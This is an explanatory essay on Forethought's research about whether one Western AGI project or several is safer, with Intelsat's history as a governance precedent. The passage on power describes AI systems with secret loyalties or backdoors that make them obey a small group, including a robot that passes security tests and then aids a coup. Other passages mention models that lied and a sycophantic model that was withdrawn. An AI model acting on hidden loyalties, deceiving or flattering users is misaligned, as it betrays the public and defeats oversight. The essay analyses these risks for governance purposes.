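# Forethought's proposals for who should build AGI: one Western project or several, and the Intelsat model

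## Forethought and the question of who should build AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people can. Private companies are trying to build it, and most of the leading ones are in the United States. Forethought, a research non-profit in Oxford, has asked whether these companies should continue the work or whether a single national project, or one run jointly by several governments, should take over. Its researchers judge these options above all by the risk that a small group of people, or one country, will emerge from the transition to AGI with power that nobody else can check.

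Private donors fund Forethought. On its *About us* page, its staff write that once AI can substitute for human researchers, the world will see "a century's worth of progress compressed into years". Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded the group. In their launch post, *Forethought*, they guessed that AI would most likely take over the bulk of AI research within two to eight years. On that timetable, a treaty that takes a decade to negotiate could come too late, which helps explain why MacAskill's later design starts with a handful of governments and a temporary agreement.

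### The papers and their standing

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote the earliest of the three main texts, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024). They ask what would change if the West had one AGI project instead of several, and guess, with a great deal of doubt, that having one would do more harm than good. They call it a "rough research note" and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

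In March 2025 MacAskill and Hadshar followed with Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a study of the organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. It is a more finished piece of work. They want Intelsat considered alongside the precedents people usually cite, but they do not argue that it is clearly a better one, or that governments ought to build AGI together.

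MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), which contains a full design for an "Intelsat for AGI" and a draft treaty in plain English. The project would be led by the US, with allied governments as partners. He opens by saying that he does not currently plan to pursue this line of research and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He gives them anyway because proposals on this scale are usually too general to judge, and because a detailed plan would be useful if some shock suddenly made politicians want such a project.

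The design is the first of seven pieces in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). The series also includes the Intelsat study, a note on whether the first AGI project might become a de facto world government, and a note on restricting only the most dangerous AI capabilities while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. Another note outlines a convention under which, once AI crossed agreed thresholds, the US would pause frontier development for a month and call other nations together to draft treaties. The remaining two pieces are background research on voting rules in international organisations and on the founding of the United Nations.

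### What the terms mean

The 2025 and 2026 papers define AGI differently. MacAskill and Hadshar counted a model, or several models together, as AGI if it matched the most capable people at practically every economically important cognitive task. A year later MacAskill dropped the word "cognitive" and added a cost requirement. Under his definition, the system must do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, and do them more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A system that matched the best lawyers and engineers but cost more than they do would meet the first definition but not the second. Read literally, the definitions would also disagree about a system that could do the cognitive tasks but not physical work such as bricklaying. MacAskill acknowledges that his definition sets a much higher bar than some people have in mind. The definition matters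 for his draft treaty, which ties the deadline for a permanent agreement partly to the date when AGI arrives and lets an expert committee decide that date if necessary.

An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that could follow once AI does most AI research itself, because each better system would speed up the research that produces the next. MacAskill mentions algorithmic efficiency improving so much within a year that the same computing power does 100,000 times as much, and an economy that doubles every year. None of this is certain. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) includes "not much" among the possible outcomes of AGI, in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

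Power concentration means that one country or a small group gains far more control over AI than any rival, and through AI, far more control over everyone else. Hadshar and Davidson give two reasons to fear it. The first is that most people would lose influence over the future, which is unfair and would probably lead humanity to explore fewer kinds of future. The second is that a group with a large enough lead might seize control permanently.

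The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage. The footnotes to *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, in the version on the discussion forum LessWrong, give two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a level of advantage sufficient for complete world domination. Davidson tends to define it as control of more than 99% of economic output, with the ability to keep that control indefinitely. Davidson's definition is met only once the holder has more or less taken over the world, so a safeguard against that might come too late to prevent the advantage Bostrom describes.

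How long any lead lasts depends partly on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Weights can be copied by file transfer, so a thief can get the model and wipe out the lead without doing the research or using the enormous computing power that training takes.

### The calls for a Manhattan Project or a CERN

In Forethought's newsletter summary of the 2024 paper, Hadshar and Davidson said they wrote it because people had begun to discuss a Manhattan Project for AI, but hardly anyone had analysed whether one would be a good idea. The name refers to the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb.

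Miotti and Wasil (2023) had already proposed a gentler-sounding "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, in *Taking control*, written for the AI safety summit that Britain held that year. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the world's only AGI project, with scientists from every signatory country working behind national-security-grade protection. Everyone else would face a cap on the computation used to train a model. Miotti and Wasil suggested 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly what they believed ChatGPT had needed. The consortium would study how to control advanced systems and build them only once its researchers and world leaders had positive evidence that they could do so safely. It would also maintain an emergency switch for halting AI development and rehearse using it. Although CERN is associated with open science, this plan is a stricter monopoly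 than any of the American proposals, since it would bind the whole world.

The Manhattan Project comparison became prominent in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicted that the US would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", Congress to find trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He expected a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government rather than literal nationalisation, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Once the dangerous period had passed, companies would develop civilian uses privately, as Boeing had used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

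Aschenbrenner calls this mainly a forecast, though he also calls the project the only sane option. He doubts that any private company could protect its model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. He also thinks regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, when officials might have only days and ambiguous evidence to decide whether to delay a training run while a rival catches up. His argument about who would command superintelligence bears most directly on Forethought's concerns. He writes that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Private companies aren't given nuclear weapons to keep the government's in check, and state power has instead been restrained for centuries by courts, constitutional limits and generals' refusal to follow illegal orders.

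Hadshar and Davidson share Aschenbrenner's fear of unchecked power but tentatively reach the opposite conclusion. They disagree with him about whether the old restraints on government would still hold if a government also controlled the only advanced AI. The centuries-long record he cites comes from a world in which governments needed many people's cooperation to do anything, and an AGI project might remove that need. That record is still better than that of AI companies, whose special governance structures, Aschenbrenner points out, collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

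The idea reached Congress in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended first a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission advises lawmakers on relations with China, and all twelve members voted for the report. It defines AGI somewhat inconsistently, as systems that are as good as or better than people in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Most writers call the latter superintelligence.

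The commission's specific measures were less dramatic than its headline. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order ahead of others in a supplier's queue. Several companies could hold such contracts and keep competing, so a government could carry out everything the commission specified and still have several AGI projects.

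Others took the secrecy of the original Manhattan Project more seriously. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports the results of a year spent working out how to set up and secure a national project, and asserts that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objected that comparisons with nuclear weapons were misdirecting AI policy. MacAskill and Hadshar objected more specifically that the Manhattan Project made a weapon and CERN does science, while AGI is a general-purpose technology that people will probably use mostly for commerce. They therefore looked at communications satellites instead.

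### Four possible arrangements

MacAskill compares four ways of organising AGI development: private companies continuing under regulation, a project run by the US government alone, a project sponsored and overseen by a coalition of governments, and a global effort led by the United Nations. The coalition he mainly has in mind is one of democracies that includes the US. He uses it as his reference point and compares each of the other options with it.

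Compared with a purely American project, a coalition puts more constraints on any single country and would look more legitimate to the rest of the world. Partner governments would insist on checks because each would fear domination by the others. MacAskill also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is safer than one leader picked at random. That reasoning works only where the median member decides, but his own design gives the US a majority of votes on ordinary matters. Pooled resources might also give the coalition a longer lead and therefore more time to pause at a dangerous moment. On the other side, he warns that bureaucracy could let competitors overtake the project or produce mistakes bad enough to lose control of the AI. Having more participants also gives spies more people to steal the weights from.

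The comparison with regulated companies troubles him most. A coalition is more likely to end up as the only AGI developer, and a sole developer has less reason to race and more time to deal with faulty systems. Government involvement could also improve security. But a monopoly would make abuse of power more likely and would probably slow innovation.

A UN project would have the strongest claim to represent humanity and the best chance of including China, whose absence from a Western coalition could lead to a race or a war. But MacAskill considers it less feasible because it would require larger concessions to authoritarian states, and a deadlock in the Security Council could paralyse it.

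Hadshar and Davidson ask about centralisation, which some options on this list involve and others do not. They define it as merging all the Western projects or closing all but the leader, so that just one project does the large-scale initial training of models. An American government project or a coalition with a monopoly would fit that definition, but an industry in which several companies train their own models would not. This holds even if a regulator strictly controlled each training run.

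### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

No developer has a monopoly now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models and are close together, while Chinese developers are some months behind. This line-up fits the 2024 paper, in which Hadshar and Davidson treated "Western" as nearly a synonym for "American". They counted Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centres are in the US, and they expected AGI to arrive before a serious developer could emerge outside the US and China. They thought that if Western projects did spread to other countries, merging them would do more good, because regulators struggle to restrain a race across borders, but also more harm, because it would concentrate more power.

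Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of months in superintelligence might decide a war.

Washington was slow to take up the commission's idea. In February 2025, according to Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioners were still pressing for their project while the Trump administration and Congress preferred light regulation of the industry. By the summer of 2026 the discussion had turned to government ownership. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported that President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case from the left a few days earlier. On 6 June Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, described negotiations over OpenAI, with the details still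 unsettled. In July, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting a broader scheme in which leading AI companies would each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds.

These were statements, talks and a proposal, and even a completed deal of this kind would fall well short of a Manhattan Project. A shareholder with 5% of each of several rival companies receives a share of their profits but does not decide what they train, and the companies still compete. The larger effect might be political, since a government that profits from every leading developer has less reason to restrain any of them. Supporters of a real takeover want much more. In October 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) was still calling for the government to take the companies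 out of private hands altogether. Aschenbrenner's forecast still has a year or two to run, and he expected the US government to appear inactive until shortly before it acted, as it had in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic.

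## One Western AGI project or several

Davidson and Hadshar compare one Western project with several on how hard developers would race, how far power would concentrate, and how easily someone could steal the technology. They consider the overall effect very unclear, but tentatively guess that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power. Readers on LessWrong challenged most steps in the argument, and some of Davidson and Hadshar's replies changed the analysis more than the original note did.

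### Racing

Companies competing to build AGI are under pressure to move fast, which may lead them to neglect safety. A single Western project would remove most of that pressure, although teams inside it might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that the gain would be large, because regulation could also slow the companies down. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

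One commenter had seen no such "race to the top" in the previous year. The commenter later added that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. One of the authors agreed that this weakened the case for competition, but doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better.

How merging would affect the race with China is harder to predict. Merging might lengthen the US lead by pooling Western computing power. If the US is three months ahead, it can pause for at most three months before China catches up, so a longer lead would allow a longer pause. Speeding up early could therefore let the US slow down between human-level and superintelligent AI, when safety work is most valuable. The US would only use its lead this way if it knew roughly how far ahead it was and behaved rationally.

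But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If merging added six months to the American lead and China's response took six months off it, both countries would reach AGI sooner and neither would have more time to pause. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would also be hard to stop at the crucial moment. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging would probably intensify this race.

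A merged project might not even be faster. Xavier O'Rourke argued this on 5 December 2024 in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Forethought's note. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and failed training runs, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve less, and the best of several competing companies would probably be better run than a lone project. Hadshar tentatively agreed the same day, but said she might change her mind if the central project had much more computing power.

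One commenter on LessWrong argued that centralisation would slow progress a great deal, and called this the most important consideration missing from the paper. Another commenter attributed that view to John Wentworth. The argument relied on a comparison with nuclear fusion, where many small projects in the 1960s gave way to a few very large reactors of one design and progress slowed to a crawl. Others in the thread thought progress in fusion had instead depended on better magnets and electronics.

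One of the authors conceded that they had counted slowness only as a drawback, when it could also give people more time to make AI safe. The author still disliked the idea of gaining time through bureaucracy, since it would also make the project less competent at safety work. A slow American project gives the world more time only if China doesn't use the delay to catch up, so anyone who welcomes the slowdown has to give up some of the longer lead that was supposed to allow a pause.

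### Power

A single project would have more resources than any one of several competitors, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. The public would probably also get worse AI. Competing companies have to sell good models soon and cheaply, but a monopolist can sell a weaker model at a high price and keep the best one to strengthen its own position. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind systems far more useful than today's chatbots, so people without access would lose much of their ability to shape their own lives.

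The project would also grow closer to the US government. The president has limited time, and officials can involve themselves more deeply in one project than in five. The project would gain access to state resources, and it and the government would become less able to check each other.

The most worrying possibility is a secret loyalty, a hidden bias in an AI system towards the interests of its developers or another small group. The system might give slightly slanted advice, or have a backdoor that makes it obey someone it shouldn't. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how this could lead to a seizure of power. People planning a coup have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but AI could do those jobs instead. The report's example is a military robot that passes its security tests and later helps to carry out a coup. Once AI systems do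 AI research, a secretly loyal one could also pass its loyalty on to its successors.

One of the report's remedies is for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty does not control every system. A single Western project would leave them with only one supplier. This is the clearest advantage of having several projects, and it does not depend on any forecast about China. Having several projects isn't a complete defence, because fierce competition might also give chief executives an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty.

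A well-designed central project could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, publishing its risk analyses, and accepting a ban on lobbying or buying media companies. Davidson and Hadshar replied that a company with competitors has to sell its models to survive, while a monopoly would open itself up only because a policy required it. They asked what would stop such a project from ignoring the policy once it had enormous power, and had seen no convincing answer. MacAskill's later case for a monopoly held by a coalition of governments is partly an attempt to answer that question.

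### Security

A merged project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them, and probably the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target and might attract heavier attacks before its defences were ready. In an example from the comments, three laboratories with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000, which gives spies more people to recruit. Davidson and Hadshar think merging would do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive to try.

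Several readers thought this was too generous to the companies. A thief needs only one copy, so the least secure laboratory sets the level of protection for all of them. One commenter supposed that an attacker has a 50% chance of robbing a single central project. If there are three projects, and the attacker's chance against each is only 33% because the effort is spread more thinly, the chance of at least one theft is

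1 − 0.67<sup>3</sup> ≈ 70%.

If one project had a 50% chance of theft, three projects would be as safe only if the chance for each fell to about 21%, since the chance of at least one theft would then be 1 − 0.79<sup>3</sup>, or roughly 50%.

The calculation treats the three attempts as independent. But software that all three companies use could let the attacker into all of them if it has a flaw, or keep the attacker out if it is secure. If the attempts always succeeded or failed together, the chance of a theft would be 33%, which is lower than with one project. So even with the commenter's invented figures, whether several projects are more secure than one depends on how closely the attempts are linked.

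One author accepted that a single project would probably be more secure, but said that what matters is whether several could be secure enough. The author expected that the US government could protect two to five projects at security level 4 and perhaps level 5. These are the top levels on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and are meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

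Another reader objected that the note compared the two arrangements on the same date, when a merged project would have better models and therefore more to steal. If the models were equally good, the reader argued, the motive for theft should be the same and the central project should have better defences. The reply was that merging would itself signal to Beijing that Washington considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate. The reader found this plausible but said that a merger for safety might send a different message. Apart from the extra capability, the note's argument depends on how Chinese leaders would interpret an American decision to merge, and nobody in the thread offered evidence about that.

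Davidson and Hadshar expect the government to either provide strong security for several projects or require the companies to have it, rather than leave security to the companies alone. They say companies might meet even very strict standards because AGI would be so profitable, but admit that officials could find compliance hard to audit.

### More projects, more chances to fail

The most serious objection on LessWrong was that more projects mean more chances of building a misaligned AI, one that doesn't do what people intend. A commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs, with every project making at least one draw. If each project has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI and the draws are independent, five projects have a 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 23% chance of producing at least one.

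One of the authors answered that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible laboratory could share a solution to alignment, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous, or show competitors a safe way to work that still makes money. On that view, the danger is that every project fails. The same 5% gives very different results depending on who is right:

| Number of projects | Chance that at least one is misaligned | Chance that all are misaligned |
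|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 0.000002% |

These figures exaggerate the contrast, because laboratories use similar methods and are likely to make the same mistakes. The underlying disagreement is whether a good AI can protect people from a bad one. The commenter thought attack was easier than defence, since people are easy to kill, give in to threats and are vulnerable to engineered pandemics, and doubted that companies would hand valuable secrets to their competitors. The author expected good AI to win for the next few years, but admitted that this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman and able to design world-ending weapons. That is a large concession, because an intelligence explosion would lead to superhuman AI.

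In the later exchange, which mentions OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in spring 2025, the author had become more worried about racing. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. One possible reason, based on the table, is that a second project provides most of the protection against every project failing, while the next four mainly add chances for one to go wrong. A second project is also enough to end a monopoly, though two are easier to bring under one person's control than six.

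### Whether a merger is inevitable

In an appendix, Forethought accepts that if the West is going to have one project anyway, it would be better to start designing a good one now, but denies that a merger is inevitable. One argument for inevitability is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought replies that a second project can survive as long as total revenue is more than double the cost of training.

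Suppose training an AGI costs 100 and the market is worth 250. One company would make a profit of 150. Two companies splitting the market equally would make 25 each, while three would lose money, so the market can support two. But competition usually lowers prices. If a price war shrank the market to 180, two companies would receive 90 each and lose 10, and a company that foresaw this would stay out. A second company profits only if competition reduces total revenue by less than a fifth. One commenter observed that competition had already pushed AI prices close to the cost of running the models. Forethought's other points, that competition encourages innovation and that antitrust law discourages monopolies, may therefore matter more than the doubling rule.

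Another argument is that the leader will pull so far ahead that the number of competitors stops mattering. An intelligence explosion inside one company might give it a decisive strategic advantage. But faster research gives a company such a lead only if its competitors don't speed up as well, and the strongest American developers are still close together.

Davidson and Hadshar would restrain the leader in three ways:

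- Outsiders would oversee how it trains and uses its AI.
- It would have to offer the public cheap access to models close to its best.
- It would have to sell competitors the weights of older models, trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

They think these measures could make a decisive advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well. The most concrete measure is the sale of older weights. Competitors would be a year behind if effective compute grew tenfold a year, but only about ten weeks behind if it grew 100,000-fold, which MacAskill considers possible from better algorithms alone. In both cases, the leader's model would still have ten times the effective compute. Each sale would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

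The remaining argument is that national security will force the government to step in. The authors agree that the government will want to be heavily involved, but it could use defence contracts and partnerships and leave the companies separate. One commenter expected this, predicting that officials would use emergency powers or quiet pressure and avoid a merger because it would slow things down. Several projects would remain, but the president would have a great deal of control over all of them, so counting projects can understate how concentrated power has become.

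### Improving either arrangement

Davidson and Hadshar list several ways their guess could be wrong. Perhaps only a central project can be made secure, or regulation will fail to reduce racing between companies. China might lack the chips to respond to a merger. Someone might design a central project with reliable checks, or the realistic versions of a competitive industry might be bad.

Their judgement also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and say they have not modelled the trade-off. If a merger cut that risk by a quarter, it would remove two percentage points from an 8% risk and ten from a 40% risk. If permanent dictatorship were equally bad, someone who put the risk at 40% could accept five times as much extra risk of dictatorship in return than someone who put it at 8%. When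 a reader made a similar point, one of the authors replied that a higher estimate would not settle the matter, because merging might worsen the race with China and some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

Given this doubt, they advise improving whichever arrangement comes about rather than pushing for a merger. They expect the quality of a central project, or of the regulation of several, to matter more than the number of projects. Better security and reliable ways to detect secret loyalties would help in either case. A commenter who disagreed with some of the note's claims supported this advice, arguing that the president and a few close advisers would decide whether to merge the projects but would leave the details to people who are easier to reach.

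Forethought also suggests arrangements between the two extremes. Several companies could keep training their own models but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. Alternatively, a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies. In the version described in the comments, more than five companies would adapt and sell the models, and the central project could not sell services, lobby or try to influence public opinion.

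This second design would end the Western race to train ever larger models, but companies would still compete for customers. It still counts as centralisation by the authors' definition, and the project would keep some of the most dangerous powers. It would hold the original weights and be allowed to train AI agents to do AI research, so an intelligence explosion could begin inside it. A secret loyalty hidden during the initial training might also survive in every company's product. The commenter who proposed the design said more work was needed to determine whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

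## How Intelsat was governed and what it shows about AGI

A monopoly on AGI would be less dangerous if its owners could restrain one another. In their Forethought study, MacAskill and Hadshar chose Intelsat as a model because one country had nearly all the technology but gave its partners a say in running the project.

### From the space race to a treaty

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first man into space on 12 April 1961. Two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the US could win the space race. Lyndon Johnson, the vice-president, recommended in a report a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, and Kennedy announced both in May. The US was behind in space generally but ahead in communications satellites, which could also carry American media to newly independent countries. According to Kenny Grosselin's history of the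 policy, three administrations put cooperation with other countries, especially decolonising ones, ahead of short-term profit.

The government also feared a monopoly by AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the US and had told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so a network needs many satellites and expensive ground stations. Most calls ran between the US and Europe, and the company had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. Officials preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

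In August 1962 Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, which created COMSAT, a private company mandated to build a global satellite system with other nations. Telephone and telegraph carriers received half the shares and the general public the other half. Each group had six seats on the board, and the US president filled three more.

Within a month the US had decided to leave the UN and developing countries out of the talks, because it expected them to demand one vote per country. European governments considered building a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc. The US insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. An interim agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time for the moon landing but about two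 years after the agreement's target.

Talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969, and the agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the US vote at 40%, ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition lasting until 1979, and included a procedure for setting up separate systems. Domestic satellites, regional systems and finally fibre-optic cables then took business from Intelsat. With the Cold War over and competition driving prices down, its members turned it into a private company in 2001.

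### What members paid and received

The treaty's cost estimate for the system was $200 million. Each member paid a percentage of the cost, called its quota, which also set its share of ownership and its votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. The American quota came to $122 million, the British one to $16.8 million and the Vatican's to $100,000. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) includes the full list.

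Users paid charges that covered running costs, gradual repayment of capital and a return on it. Members received the repayments and return in proportion to their quotas, so a country that had invested heavily but made few calls earned money from the heavier users. Members could also own their ground stations, and their companies could bid for contracts. When bids matched on quality, price and delivery, COMSAT had to try to spread the work according to the quotas.

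Under the treaty, members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts royalty-free, but only for Intelsat's own system, and the right did not cover rockets. A French company, for example, could use the technology to bid for Intelsat's next satellite, but had no free licence to build a competing one. These rights were narrower than the free access to all inventions and technical data that Forethought lists among the benefits.

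American control of rockets also protected the monopoly. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965) set policy on helping foreign satellite programmes. Forethought's timeline says it prohibited launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites in the US, but the policy was looser than a ban. In the 1967 wording, the White House supported "a single global commercial communications satellite system" and stated that the US "may decline to make available space technology". Europe's Ariane rocket did not arrive until 1979, so an American refusal could be almost as effective as a ban. France and Germany launched a regional satellite on an American rocket in 1974, after the permanent agreement had made such systems more acceptable.

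### Counting the votes

MacAskill and Hadshar say the US started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Those figures cannot both be right. The treaty limited newcomers to 17% in total and reduced every founder's share in proportion, so each founder kept at least 83% of its original votes. Starting from 60.1%, the US could have fallen to 49.9%. But the treaty's annex gives the American quota as 61.0%, and

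61.0 × 0.83 ≈ 50.6.

The nineteen quotas in the annex also add up to exactly 100 with the American quota at 61.0. The correct starting share is therefore 61.0%, and 60.1% is probably a typo with two digits swapped.

| Members | Votes at the start (%) | Votes with newcomers at their limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5 | 7.1 |
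| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

An ordinary decision needed a majority of the votes cast, so the US could pass it alone if enough other members attended. Fourteen kinds of major decision, including those on satellite type, budgets, large contracts and user charges, needed 12.5 more votes than the largest member held, or 73.5 at the start. The US therefore needed support from other members, who had 39 votes between them and could not pass a major decision without the US.

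Canada had 3.75 votes, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, a total of 8.5. Even with all three on its side, the US needed four more votes from Europe. Britain had 8.4, and France and Germany had 6.1 each, so any one of them could supply the missing votes. So Europe could block a major decision only by staying almost completely united.

If members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for some decisions about the first satellites and initial global coverage. The US, Canada, Japan and Australia could then go ahead even if every European government objected.

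These thresholds stayed fixed while the shares changed. Once non-European newcomers had 4.4% of the votes, they and the three non-European allies could together supply 12.5%, so the US would no longer need Europe's votes for any major decision. A future treaty meant to guarantee particular allies a say would have to adjust its thresholds as members join. Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously, although they all knew how a vote would go.

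### Lessons for an AGI project

MacAskill and Hadshar's main lesson is that a leader can gain by sharing control. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and had ordered its first satellite before the treaty, so the US could have gone ahead alone. The US committed to a joint system before consulting its partners because it wanted a diplomatic victory, which it could not win by imposing a system on them. In *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity*, Slotten also credits US policymakers with the decision to open the system to all countries.

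The US had a practical reason to share satellites that it might not have with AGI. A satellite call needed a ground station at each end, so every country that built one made the network more useful to Americans. An American AGI could do the same work at home even if no other country took part. The diplomatic motive might still apply, and so might the need for foreign chips and researchers.

Intelsat also suggests that a small group can agree quickly and leave the hardest terms for later. Its founders reached an interim treaty only two years after the American law. They promised that the permanent arrangements would be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and would give all parties a chance to influence general policy. They aimed to bring these into force by January 1970, but the interim treaty had no expiry date and stayed in force until its replacement was ready.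 The delay gave the US three more years under rules that favoured it.

Intelsat also shows that founding a project is a chance to steer a technology. MacAskill and Hadshar credit the government with getting geostationary satellites instead of AT&T's design, and suggest that an AGI project could similarly fund safe applications and prohibit dangerous ones. *Satellite communications* (Wasserman, 1979) supports the general idea. In its account, shifting alliances of governments and companies fought over the technology, and the outcome determined which of its possibilities were developed.

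The international organisation deserves less of the credit. COMSAT had ordered Early Bird before the treaty was made, and the treaty already specified a synchronous orbit for the first phase. The US government had set the initial direction by keeping AT&T from controlling the system, and it might have been able to do the same through a purely American company. Choosing an orbit is also easier than choosing what a general-purpose AI can do, since the same model may be good at both medicine and weapons research.

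*INTELSAT* (Levy, 1975) describes a regime that grew out of both technology and politics and began with a single global agency. According to *INTELSAT*, one agency could no longer accommodate the political interests involved once people understood the technology's full potential. If AGI followed that pattern, members would start to want their own projects just as they realised how much power the shared one had.

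### Where AGI differs

The potential benefits of AGI are much larger than those of satellite communications. MacAskill and Hadshar cite estimates of about $23 billion for today's satellite communications market and over $600 billion for AI, even before AGI. They think this makes agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth an enormous amount. It also makes sharing more important, both with countries outside the project and among groups within each member country. But the leader would also have far more to gain by keeping everything.

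AGI would also matter more to armed forces than Intelsat's satellites did. The Pentagon wanted to use the civilian satellites for everything except classified messages, and armed forces built separate systems for those. Even so, American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from the military systems. An AGI that designs products could probably also plan military operations and find weaknesses in enemy computers, which would make a separate civilian project much harder to maintain.

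MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or giving only a few founders full access to the technology. Limiting membership to the Five Eyes would leave out Taiwan, where TSMC makes advanced chips, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines needed to produce them.

Governments were already deeply involved in satellites when Intelsat was founded. American agencies had developed much of the technology and controlled the rockets, and governments had treated communications networks as strategic assets for half a century. With AGI, private companies lead development and own most of the chips, so governments would have to hire experts quickly and either persuade or overrule the current developers. Congress gave the carriers half of COMSAT, which is one precedent for offering companies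 a stake in return for their cooperation.

The US also depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites. It could build the satellites itself, though it needed allies to allow ground stations and help reserve radio frequencies. To build AGI, it needs TSMC, ASML and foreign researchers. That gives allies more bargaining power and the US more reason to include them, though they may hold out for better terms. Allies could lose this bargaining power once the US has enough chips or can make its own.

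### A lead that might grow

The promise to renegotiate is the hardest part of the Intelsat model to apply to AGI. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Europe accepted weak terms for a few years, expecting to bargain from a stronger position later. The US cared most about early decisions, such as the type of satellite, and expected to lose influence afterwards anyway. It did lose influence, and the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout* put the US share, held by COMSAT, at 23% in the mid-1980s, when Intelsat had grown from eleven members to 109.

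An intelligence explosion could instead increase the leader's advantage. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the US might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Allies would also have reason to refuse. Suppose the Netherlands accepts a small vote now in return for new talks in five years. If the US has pulled far ahead by then and no longer needs Dutch machines, it can attend the talks and reject every change, and under an interim treaty like Intelsat's, the old terms would continue.

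Nobody knows whether the US lead will grow, so the US might still offer allies later concessions in return for help now. Allies most need that promise to be binding if the lead grows, because if it shrinks they can bargain for better terms anyway. But a growing lead would also give the US the strongest reason to break the promise. An ally that understands this should demand permanent terms while its help is still essential, and the negotiations would then lose much of the speed that made Intelsat attractive.

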